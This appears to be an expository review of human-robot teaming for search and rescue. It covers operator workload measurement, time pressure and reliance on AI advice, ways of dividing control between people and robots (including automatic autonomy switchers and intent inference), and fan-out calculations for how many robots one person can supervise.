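Physiological estimates of workload come from sensors on the body that record signals such as brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. They run continuously without questioning the operator, so software could respond to them, perhaps by holding back minor alerts. Wickens notes that such measures generally cannot distinguish which resource is running short. Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics* (2023) describes a method that tries to do this. Julie Adams and her team use wearable sensors to estimate overall workload and seven components of it, including cognitive, visual and fine-motor load. They trained the estimation program on data from a different kind of work, then applied it to one person who deployed over 100 robots. Adams says that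 the estimates could be matched to what the person was doing. This is promising, but it is the developer's own account, and workload has no true value to check the estimates against.

Workload has no known true value, so researchers can only compare measures of it with each other, and several studies have found that these measures disagree. In a controlled experiment, Babaei and colleagues compared the Task Load Index with a newer questionnaire based on Wickens's theory. They found little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed or were sensitive to the differences that matter to designers. A single measure that suggests acceptable workload is therefore weak evidence that an operator is coping. A better test combines ratings, physiological signals and task performance, as some critics of the questionnaires have recommended.

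### Working out a Task Load Index score

Hart and Staveland developed the index from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. Operators rate six scales from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Three scales concern the demands of the task and three concern the person's response to it. Under NASA's procedure, the operator then sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15. These might be the answers of the operator with the three search robots:

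| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance (a high rating means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,045 |

The plain average is 330 ÷ 6, or 55, and the weighted score is 1,045 ÷ 15, or about 70. The two differ mostly because this operator never picked physical demand, so its rating of 10 does not count toward the weighted score. The other five ratings average 64. The weighted score is nearly six points higher still because the operator gave the most weight to mental demand and time pressure, which also have the highest ratings.

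The weights are there because people mean different things by workload. Another operator might give the same ratings but consider physical strain the main burden and mental demand irrelevant. Swapping those two weights lowers the score to about 46.

Many researchers now leave the weights out. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes the unweighted score as common practice because weighting takes time and has no clear added benefit. But *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) warns that the two versions sometimes correlate highly but can differ greatly in specific cases. They differ in the example above mostly because of one irrelevant scale. Sitting at a screen requires little physical effort, so the unweighted score will often make a remote operator's work look lighter than it feels. A weighted score from one study is also not comparable with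 an unweighted score from another.

Both scores are above the typical level. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores clustered evenly around an average of 42. In another review, people who did nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8, so zero is not a realistic minimum. A score of 70 does not mean twice the workload of 35, because equal steps on the scale do not correspond to equal steps in workload. The scale also meets only 38% of a checklist of good practice in developing scales, according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots. The index can show that one interface is much more tiring than another for the same people, but a difference of a few points means little.

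### Deciding against the clock

Time pressure raises workload and changes how people decide. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that hurried people attend to the most obvious cues, consider fewer alternatives and stick more firmly to their first choice. In one theory, people collect evidence until they have enough to decide, and they settle for less evidence under time pressure. For example, an operator who needs to route a robot around a fallen ceiling might choose the first of three listed stairwells without looking at the other two.

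Choosing a route without comparing the alternatives may still be the right decision, because another corridor could close while the operator compares them. Neerincx and colleagues also point out that experts often develop rules of thumb that work well when information is poor. Time pressure is therefore likely to do more harm to novices, such as the plant workers at Fukushima, than to people who have searched many buildings.

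The effect on reliance is harder to predict, because an operator with no time to check an alert can either accept it or ignore it. Neerincx and colleagues list uncritical acceptance and uncritical rejection as risks.

Some of the evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on an AI comes from medicine. In one experiment, 28 pathology practitioners estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI's estimate and with and without time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports their reliance on the AI on a scale where higher values mean that they followed it more closely. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives similar figures, 0.49 and 0.55, and adds that the practitioners' confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

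*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that the AI made the estimates more accurate on average and that time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy. The result looks worse for the question of whether the percentage was above or below 25. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, practitioners replaced their own answer with the AI's, which corrected 29 mistakes but made 38 correct answers wrong. The matching numbers suggest that all three papers analyse the same 560 estimates, so they should count as one experiment.

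*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that people under time pressure relied on the AI more, were slightly less accurate, and scored lower on two measures of whether they relied on it at the right times. When threatened with losing money, people instead took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy and their use of the advice still got worse. Making people think for longer therefore doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

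There is much less evidence that time pressure makes people reject a machine's help. Hart and Staveland observed that people who feel overloaded drop tasks, which suggests that some operators would stop checking alerts altogether. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that practitioners who were more confident in their unaided judgement relied slightly less on the AI, but the result was borderline (p = 0.050) and does not concern time pressure. The Fukushima responders refused to use autonomy because they distrusted it, not because they were hurried.

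On this evidence, a hurried operator is somewhat more likely to go along with the machine. However, the shift in the pathology experiment was small, and an AI that comments on tissue samples is very different from a detector that has already sent an operator 60 false alerts. After that many, the operator may get into the habit of ignoring alerts more quickly than the habit of following them.

### When the number of machines changes

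An operator's workload also depends on what they were doing a moment earlier, which researchers call workload history. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, using simulated drone swarms, groups that move together and can gain or lose members during a mission. Participants watched seven-second clips in which one drone disappeared, then chose its colour from four options and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which changed by two between clips or stayed the same size. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of 4 to 16 drones between clips.

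Hunt and colleagues compared workload ratings for swarms of the same size shown after different clips. For example, when people went from 10 drones up to 12, they generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when they had just watched 12. When they came down from 14, they generally rated it the same or higher. Perceived workload therefore tended to lag behind small changes in swarm size, while accuracy was similar after increases and reductions. Changes of four drones produced a similar but weaker pattern. With changes of eight, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every reduction. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a reset, in which a large change jolts people so much that the previous load no longer matters.

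The reset is the least secure of these findings. Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline, but the differences shrank. A reset would explain that, but so would the absence of any effect. The paper reports no significance tests, and each study had fewer than 20 people. Several participants described panic or stress when many more drones appeared, which supports the idea that large jumps are startling. However, the average surprise rating was only slightly higher after increases than after decreases, at about 2.3 against 1.9 out of 5.

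Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add machines a few at a time and use larger changes to clear the workload that lingers after the number of machines is reduced. This advice takes little effort to follow, but a rescue team cannot usually choose when a robot drops out, and the smallest swarm in the studies was larger than a team of three robots. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. Operators would then assign tasks and handle new problems, which the clips did not test.

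### Warnings through touch

If people do have separate resources for different senses, a designer could give a busy operator more information through an idle sense. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this using touch. Eighteen students and research staff watched a simulated self-driving car or drone through four camera feeds on three large monitors. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it. The participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order, then rated their situation awareness and filled in the Task Load Index.

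Each person did this with the screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. The vest had 40 small vibrating units and gave a one-second buzz for each approaching vehicle. The position of the buzz on the back showed the vehicle's direction. For the drone, buzzes on the chest or abdomen meant the threat was above or below.

| Average score | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
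| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness was higher with the vest (p < 0.001), and workload did not change detectably (p = 0.46). The drone was harder to monitor than the car, whichever display people used. Threats to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights, while threats to the car could come from 8 positions on one level.

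These results fit the theory of separate resources, but the claim about workload is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only about a 39% chance of detecting a difference in workload as small as the one they measured, so it could easily have missed a slight increase, such as the one from 5.4 to 5.8 for the drone.

The awareness scores are also self-ratings. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such ratings reflected people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. Participants said aloud where the threats were, but the published analysis covers only the ratings. The vest may therefore have made people feel better informed without making their reports more accurate.

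The vest also benefited from the simulator, which controlled every approaching vehicle and could therefore send each buzz to the right place. In a real building, a vest connected to search robots would depend on their detectors, and an operator would probably find a false buzz harder to ignore than a false icon on a screen.

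## How can the work be divided, and who decides when control changes hands?

Better displays help a busy operator take in information, but a team can also cut the operator's workload by giving some of the work to the machines. Designers have to choose which parts to hand over and whether anyone can change that choice during the mission. Every way of dividing the work takes some of the operator's attention, either before the mission, at particular moments during it, or throughout it.

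### Giving each side what it does best

The simplest scheme is fixed allocation, in which designers give each task to whichever side does it better and leave it there. In a well-known 1951 list, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues considered people better at improvising, recognising patterns and using judgement, and machines better at speed, force and repetition. In the damaged building, the three robots would drive and draw maps while the operator checked alerts and chose which floor to search next.

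Assigning each task in advance to whichever side, human or machine, does it better takes little attention during the mission because nobody has to discuss who does what. But which side is better depends on the conditions. A robot may drive well in a corridor and badly beside a glass wall, and in New York people missed two of three sets of remains on a task that Fitts's list would have given them. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, point out that designers have to define everyone's roles and abilities before the task starts, which gets harder as the surroundings become more complex and change faster.

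Rebensky and colleagues compared four fixed ways to split one task. Each of 41 people watched four simulated drones look for soldiers along possible convoy routes in five-minute missions. At the manual level, the drones photographed targets and the person labelled them as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the advice level, a drone suggested a label. At the consent level, it filled in the label and the person confirmed it. At the veto level, it filed the label itself and the person could check it afterwards. The drones found about 92% of the targets and labelled about 92% of those correctly.

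People correctly identified significantly more targets with consent and veto than with advice or manual work, and they reported less workload and stress. Advice was not measurably better than manual work, probably because the person still had to open and label every photograph. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures, but under veto people left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed.

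This favours consent as long as the radio works. The results may also make all four levels look better than they are, because the researchers excluded six people whose trust or distrust scores were far from the average, and such people are the most likely to rely on a drone too much or too little.

### Calling plays and setting priorities

Designers cannot foresee every situation, so some let the operator hand over work in larger pieces during the mission. The human-factors researchers Miller and Parasuraman proposed doing this with a playbook, as in team sports, where each play is a named plan already stored in the machines. In the damaged building, a play called "sweep" might send one robot through the rooms of a floor, keep the second in the stairwell to relay the radio signal and hold the third at the entrance. The operator chooses the play, picks the floor and perhaps swaps two robots,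 and the machines work out the movements.

Choosing and adjusting a play takes the operator's full attention only briefly, and then the operator only has to check that the plan still fits. This works well if someone wrote a suitable play before the mission. If a ceiling falls and no play covers it, the operator has to go back to commanding robots one by one when there is least time to do so.

In directed autonomy, the machines choose their own actions and the operator steers them with priorities, areas or tasks. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of different robots that works roughly this way. The mission consists of points of interest, and the robots do a different job at each type of point. The operator can steer the whole mission through these points, give one robot a task such as moving to a position or digging a trench with its leg, or drive it directly. At some points, a robot suspended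 its part of the mission and waited for the operator to choose exactly where to measure.

Directed autonomy needs almost no attention from the operator while the robots can proceed on their own, but their requests can arrive in bunches. If all three robots in the building reach an ambiguous shape in the same minute, two of them have to wait while the operator looks at the first. Because the operator chooses a robot's priority but not its route, its next move may also be harder to predict.

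### Planning for mutual help

Coactive design, developed by Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, starts from where people and machines depend on each other. For each step of a job, designers ask who can do it and who could help. A robot's laser beam may pass through a glass wall without detecting it, so an operator who notices a reflection in the camera picture should be able to draw the wall on the robot's map. The robot can also flag a warm shape in a camera view that the operator is not watching. To help each other this way, each side must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

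All this exchange takes steady attention. Stensrud and colleagues, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, expected it to be worthwhile in complex, fast-changing surroundings, and expected fixed levels of automation to do better in simple, stable ones. They then drew on workshops with military officers to rate the schemes for a fighter aircraft working with drones. In complex surroundings, they rated fixed levels as giving high coordination at a high cost, and coactive design as giving medium coordination at a medium cost.

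Those ratings, which are preliminary opinions rather than measurements, support only half of the theory. They suggest that coactive design takes less effort in a complex setting, but they do not show that it coordinates the team better. A companion paper, *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments* (Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal, 2023), proposes comparing the schemes on underwater vehicles, first in familiar coastal waters and then in poorly mapped ones, but gives no results.

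### Blending two sets of commands

In shared control, the operator and the software steer the same robot at the same time. The software combines the operator's command with its own, giving each a weight. If the operator would steer 20 degrees left, the software would steer 10 degrees right, and the two have equal weight, the robot turns 5 degrees left.

Averaging can go wrong even if both commands are sensible. If the operator steers 20 degrees left to pass a pillar and the software steers 20 degrees right, the average sends the robot straight into it. Practical systems therefore add hard limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

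Shared control reduces the need for precise steering more than the need for attention. The operator still has to keep a hand on the joystick and watch one robot, while the other two get no attention. The operator may also have to work out why the robot is not quite following commands, and usually has no control over how the software blends the commands, as Chiou and colleagues note.

### Letting a measurement trigger the change

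In adaptive automation, software changes the machine's share of the work when a measurement crosses a limit. The measurement can be of the task, such as the rate of progress, or of the operator, such as heart rate. The operator no longer has to decide when to hand over work, but has to notice each change and adjust to it.

The choice of trigger matters because task performance and bodily signs of workload can diverge, as *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) found in people in physical contact with a robot. This fits the evidence that people hide overload by trying harder. A trigger based on performance would miss an operator who is still succeeding but close to exhaustion, while one based on bodily signs might take control from an operator who is strained but doing well.

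More detailed measurements could also indicate what kind of help to give. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) describes a way to estimate workload in assembly work from video of what people attend to and do. The method can, for example, distinguish hesitation from frequent switching of attention. The researchers suggest that a robot could hand over parts more slowly when someone hesitates, and that simpler instructions might help when someone's attention switches often. However, they treat the robot's response as a later step.

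### Who may change the level of autonomy?

Most of these schemes do not specify who can change the level of autonomy during the task. With operator initiative, only the person can, and with system initiative, only the software can. With mixed initiative, either can change it and can reverse the other's changes.

Operator initiative relies on a person's judgement, but that person has to notice the need for a change while busy with something else. In earlier experiments by Chiou and two collaborators on the 2019 paper, operators switched because they saw trouble coming, because performance had already dropped, or because they preferred one level. Better displays can help operators notice when to switch. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators reacted faster when switching levels, and had a lower workload, if the screen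 showed high-level indicators of the situation.

For system initiative, the software has to recognise trouble by itself. Chiou and colleagues built a switcher that moves a robot between teleoperation and autonomous driving. It runs a second route planner in the background, which knows the map and the target but ignores sensor noise and any obstacle that is not on the map. This planner continually works out how fast the robot ought to be moving towards the target. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, then smooths it:

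new smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

A brief pause has little effect because the latest reading counts for only 6% of the smoothed error. Limits on the robot's acceleration capped the error at 0.1 metres per second. If the robot stops completely, the smoothed error rises from zero to 0.07 metres per second in 20 updates.

In the first version, the switcher changed the level whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07. The researchers chose this limit and the 6% by replaying recordings of people who had switched levels by their own judgement, and keeping the values that best matched when those people switched. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often.

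The second version used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. An error of 0.07, for instance, counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-quarter "large". The switcher then applied three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of trouble.

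Under the published definitions, a value counts as more "large" than "medium" above about 0.074. When the robot is not reversing, the fuzzy version is therefore almost the same as the old one with a slightly higher limit. The main addition is the exception for reversing, which gives the switcher a little information about what the driver is trying to do.

### The switcher in simulation

To test the switcher, Chiou and colleagues had 16 people take a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one zone, added laser scanner noise made autonomous driving unreliable. In another, the operator had to look at ten cards and say whether the two three-dimensional objects on each were the same or mirror images. A good team would have the person drive through the first zone and the software drive through the second.

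| Average per run | Operator initiative | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Workload (Task Load Index) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

All the differences in course time were statistically significant, but practice could account for some or all of the 44 seconds that mixed initiative saved. The operator-initiative runs came from an experiment that the same people had done seven months earlier, so they were already familiar with the arena, the controls and the cards when they came back for the other two conditions.

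The number of switches also suggests that the switcher did not save all that time directly. It made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average mixed run, and it made none for four of the 16 people. It may have helped indirectly, because most participants said they trusted it to step in while they dealt with the cards. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

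The comparison between system and mixed initiative is sounder, because people in the later experiment used both, in varying order. Mixed initiative was 18 seconds faster, but people found system initiative slightly less demanding (p = 0.05). Being able to switch seems to be a small burden in itself. People also switched more often than they needed to, making ten or more changes where the software made three. Those who switched often under operator initiative also tended to do so under mixed initiative (correlation 0.85), and Chiou and colleagues suspect that personality plays a big part.

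### The switcher in a real building

Chiou and colleagues then ran a test without the seven-month gap. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot around one floor of a university building. They searched for hazard signs and for soft toys that represented victims, a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each search area, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan. One office contained a box that was not on the robot's map, and shiny surfaces elsewhere naturally caused laser noise.

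Each person did the task once with teleoperation and once with each of the two kinds of initiative, in varying order. The test did not include system initiative.

| Average per run | Teleoperation | Operator initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload (Task Load Index) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

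Operator initiative was significantly faster than teleoperation (p < 0.01), which is good evidence for giving people a choice of levels. Mixed initiative was between the two in speed and did not differ significantly from either. With 12 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not establish that the switcher made things worse. But mixed initiative no longer had the advantage over operator initiative that it had shown in the simulation.

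### The conflict for control

The researchers' main explanation is that operators sometimes had a different goal from the one the switcher measured, which was progress towards a target at the centre of an office. Some operators instead drove up to a hazard sign to read the letters or get better light on it. The switcher registered this as poor progress and changed to autonomous driving. The operator took control back, and after a couple of seconds in which the switcher could not act, the same thing could happen again. Operators struggling to squeeze past the unmapped box had this trouble too. Chiou and colleagues call it the conflict for control.

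In mixed runs, the switcher made 3.4 changes on average and the operators made about 11.7, or 2.6 more than under operator initiative. This is roughly what we would expect if operators reversed most of the switcher's changes. Runs took longer when the switcher stepped in more often (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers point out that it may have stepped in more often for people who were already doing badly.

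This problem did not appear in the simulated arena. Operators there had nothing to inspect and were all trying to reach the same point, so slow progress did mean trouble. In the real building, people had good reasons to slow down or leave the planned path. The second test also removed any advantage that seven months and a previous attempt had given mixed initiative in the first. Both explanations are plausible, and the two experiments cannot separate them.

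The switcher also has a problem in unknown environments, because its background planner needs a map and a target. Rescuers may have a floor plan, but it shows the building before the collapse. If rubble blocks a corridor, the planner will still route the robot through it, and the error will stay large whoever is driving. The switcher could then pass control back and forth even though neither side is at fault.

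As remedies, Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software could work out the operator's new goal, explain the reason for a switch in control, or negotiate with the operator, who could then refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre. A robot can also ask for help instead of taking control. In the user study in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people and robots explored more area with a learned policy for sending requests than with a simple threshold, and the robots sent fewer requests.

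### Guessing what the operator wants

Several recent systems try to infer the operator's goal and share control accordingly. In Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, a person uses a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of six objects. The software starts with an equal belief in each object and updates these beliefs from the direction of the person's commands and from where an eye tracker finds them looking. It then measures how uncertain the beliefs are by their entropy:

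uncertainty = −(sum of each belief × its logarithm) ÷ logarithm of the number of objects

The result is 1 if all the objects are equally likely and 0 if the software is sure of one. It sets the operator's share of control, and the software gets the rest. These are the shares for three invented sets of beliefs:

| Beliefs about the six objects | Operator's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all six | 100% | 0% |
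| 45% for each of two, 2.5% for each of the others | 61% | 39% |
| 90% for one, 2% for each of the others | 27% | 73% |

Control shifts gradually between the operator and the software, so the arm never jumps from following one to following the other. The middle row shows a weakness. According to the published equations, the software pulls towards the average position of the objects, weighted by how likely it rates each one to be the target. If two objects are equally likely, that average is roughly halfway between them, where there may be nothing to pick up.

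Twenty people, with an average age of 22, tried this system and two others that set the shares of control by distance from the objects. Genua and colleagues report that it cut the time to pick up an object by at least 61% and the operator's input by at least 60% compared with the other two. The comparison did not include plain teleoperation, and the researchers had to choose one rival system's settings themselves because its designers had not published them. The software was also given all six objects in advance. If an operator reached for a seventh, the software would probably assign high confidence to the wrong object and take a larger share of control when it should take less.

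In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the robot drives along its own planned path while the operator watches the camera. When the operator pushes the joystick, the software predicts a cone-shaped area that the operator probably wants to enter and plans a new path through it to the final target. This method does not need a list of goals, so it suits a search, in which people discover victims along the way.

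In a test with ten people and a real robot, Zhang and colleagues' system cut the time people spent steering by 60.4% compared with direct control and by 10.1% compared with a simpler form of shared control. Most of the benefit therefore came from sharing control, not from the new way of predicting intentions. The system assumes that the robot has a map and knows its position on it, which a team in a collapsed building cannot count on.

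Other researchers have tested the predictions without sharing control. In the 25 trials in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), five people steered a robot to an area and then to an object, and in some trials the experimenters redirected them to a new area on the way. Redirecting them is a useful test because the Birmingham switcher failed to recognise when operators changed their minds. *GUIDER* (2026) replayed recordings of people steering a real robot to check whether its predictions carried over from simulation. But a recorded operator cannot react to help, so replays cannot show whether a correct prediction would prevent a conflict for control.

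Familiar laboratory objects are also an easy case for these predictions. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) ran half of its 192 trials in conditions unlike those the system had learned from, which is closer to what a rescue team would face. However, the 12 participants always used manual control first, so practice would favour every assisted method.

There is least evidence about search and rescue itself. In *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with one drone and one ground vehicle and analysed a single example mission. Their model for inferring intentions is still to come. In that mission, the operator met debris and chose to go round it without the drone's help to save time. Software deciding whether to offer help would have had to infer that the operator did not want any, which is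 harder than guessing which of six objects someone is reaching for.

### Reading the operator's state

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, used the operator's emotional state as the trigger instead. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, steered a pair of robot arms to move blocks and test tubes. One group had no help. In the other two, software took over one arm and moved it to the object while the person kept control of the other, and only the trigger differed. For one group, the trigger was a rule based on the positions of the arms and objects. For the other, help began when software detected frustration, tiredness, stress or sadness for a full second, using the person's pulse, the movement of the arms and video of the face.

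Afterwards, people watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. They described themselves as focused or happy in 57% of labels without help, 71% with the position-based rule and 79% with the emotional trigger. The paper's headline gain of 39.7% is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. On the hardest task, putting test tubes into a rack, the group with the emotional trigger completed 40% of the work on average, compared with 53% without help and 57% with the position-based rule. Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for these results, and with ten people in each group, the differences could be due to chance.

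The software also probably could not detect how people felt. It identified the correct state, out of six, 26% of the time. Since people were focused for most of the task, a program that always answered "focused" would probably have scored higher. The people who got help may have felt better for some other reason, such as being able to rest one arm.

Both assisted groups found the first and easiest task more demanding than the unassisted group did, which the researchers attributed to learning how the assistance behaved. The researchers had added pop-up messages to announce when the software was taking over, but participants concentrating on the camera view overlooked them, and minor conflicts for control followed. Wickens's theory would predict this, since the messages competed for vision, the sense that was already busiest. Participants might have noticed a sound, but a better announcement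 would probably solve only part of the problem, because operators still fought the Birmingham switcher for control even though it announced each change with an alarm and a spoken message.

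## How many machines can one person supervise?

Handing work to the machines frees some of the operator's attention, and a team can spend that attention on more machines. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Each robot takes up this share of the operator's time:

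share = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

An operator who gives each robot a fifth of their time has room for five, so fan-out is one divided by the share:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

A robot that runs alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up one minute in every five of the operator's time, so one operator can supervise five such robots (a fan-out of 4 ÷ 1 + 1). The operator attends to each robot in turn for a minute and finishes with the fifth just as the first needs attention again.

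The "plus one" is the robot the operator is dealing with, and it counts only if it keeps working while being attended to. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood compare a car, which moves while the driver steers it, with a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up. A search robot that gets stuck and waits for help is more like the factory robot, so with five of them, at most four are working at any moment.

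### Why five is too many

The calculation assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. If 4 minutes and 1 minute are instead averages, and the actual times vary randomly and independently, as in the simplest queueing models, then sometimes two or three robots need help at once and sometimes none does. The operator is idle about 20% of the time, yet on average one of the five robots is waiting. A typical request waits about a minute and a quarter before the operator gets to it.

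Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention next, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two take almost no time with a single robot. In one simulation, they varied only the robots' speed. Slower robots take longer to hit an obstacle, so people could keep more of them going. As the average number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the effort per interaction rose from 2.5 to 3.5. They calculated this effort from the fan-out and how long the robots kept moving between commands, because a person's thinking can't be timed directly. If switching between robots adds 15 seconds to each interaction in the five-robot example, the fan-out falls to 4 ÷ 1.25 + 1, or 4.2.

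An operator who has been away from a robot for four minutes has lost situation awareness of it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end. By the usual measure the robot is working well, so its neglect time has not run out, but an operator who was watching would already have turned it round.

For this reason, people often step in before the robot needs them. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place and timing how long it ran before it stopped making progress. These times were consistently longer than people allowed in practice. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots early to avoid dead ends and setting short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. If the operator in the example returns to each robot after three minutes instead of four,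 the fan-out drops again, to 3.4.

The fan-out formula in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and a team falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, the two most common models both predicted more robots than people could handle. Calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its abilities in the present conditions justify, therefore affects how many machines a person can run as well as how safely they run them.

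The formula also leaves out the work that the robots create. In the damaged building, three robots with these times would take 18 of the operator's 30 minutes. Checking alerts from the less sensitive detector would add about 6.5 minutes, which still fits. Checking alerts from the sensitive detector would add about 27, for a total of 45. The choice of detector alone can therefore make three robots too many for one operator, even when the calculated fan-out is five.

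### Harder places shorten neglect time

Neglect time depends on both the robot and its environment. Obstacles, unreliable sensors, moving vehicles and uneven ground all make a robot need help sooner. Olsen and Wood tested this with groups of eight people, who raced each other for prize money. Each person used 18 simulated robots to find 10 targets in a maze, each part of which stayed hidden until a robot had visited it. There were three kinds of robot, all with the same controls. The simplest drove straight at its goal and stopped at any obstacle, the next could bounce off obstacles, and the most advanced planned a path around everything within its sensor range.

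| Average number of robots kept active | 22% of the maze blocked | 35% of the maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.84 | 1.46 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 3.36 | 2.94 |
| Plans a path | 9.09 | 5.11 |

The planning robot did best in both mazes, but its fan-out also fell the most in the harder one, because nearly all of it came from long neglect times. Fan-out measured in an easy place is therefore likely to be most misleading for the most capable robots. Fan-out would probably be lower still in real places, because the simulated robots never crashed or fell into a hole. Olsen and Wood expected real accidents to lower people's trust and shorten the time they leave a robot alone.

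If dust and rubble in the damaged building cut neglect time from 4 minutes to 2, fan-out drops from five to three. Three robots would then take up all 30 minutes of the operator's time, leaving none for alerts, so the operator would do better to park one.

A high fan-out does not mean that much is getting done, either. In the test of speed, people kept an average of 4.4 of the slowest bouncing robots active and only 1.6 of the fastest, which moved five times as fast. Judging by speed times the number of active robots, the fast ones covered about 80% more ground. Extra robots can also get in each other's way. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, few of them could get moving, so Olsen and Wood had to spread them around the edge. A rescue team sending robots through a single doorway has the same problem. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*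 (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses similar measurements to predict both the maximum number of robots and the team's performance. The performance prediction is more useful for deciding what to send in.

### Supervision as a queue

For a large fleet, it is easier to think of the operator as someone serving a queue. Suppose a hundred vehicles each ask a question once every 50 minutes on average. Together they send 2 requests a minute. An operator who takes 20 seconds over each one can answer 3 a minute. If the requests arrive independently and the answers vary in length, the average delay is approximately

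delay = 1 ÷ (answers per minute − requests per minute) = 1 ÷ (3 − 2) = 1 minute

This includes the 20 seconds of answering. The operator is busy two-thirds of the time, and most vehicles hardly notice the wait.

If conditions get worse and each vehicle requests help once every 10 minutes, the operator receives 10 requests a minute, more than three times what they can answer. The backlog first grows by 7 vehicles a minute, and after 10 minutes about 44 vehicles are standing still. Growth slows as more vehicles wait, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. The backlog levels off at about 70 of the 100 vehicles, and each request then takes about 23 minutes to be answered, even though the operator works as fast as before.

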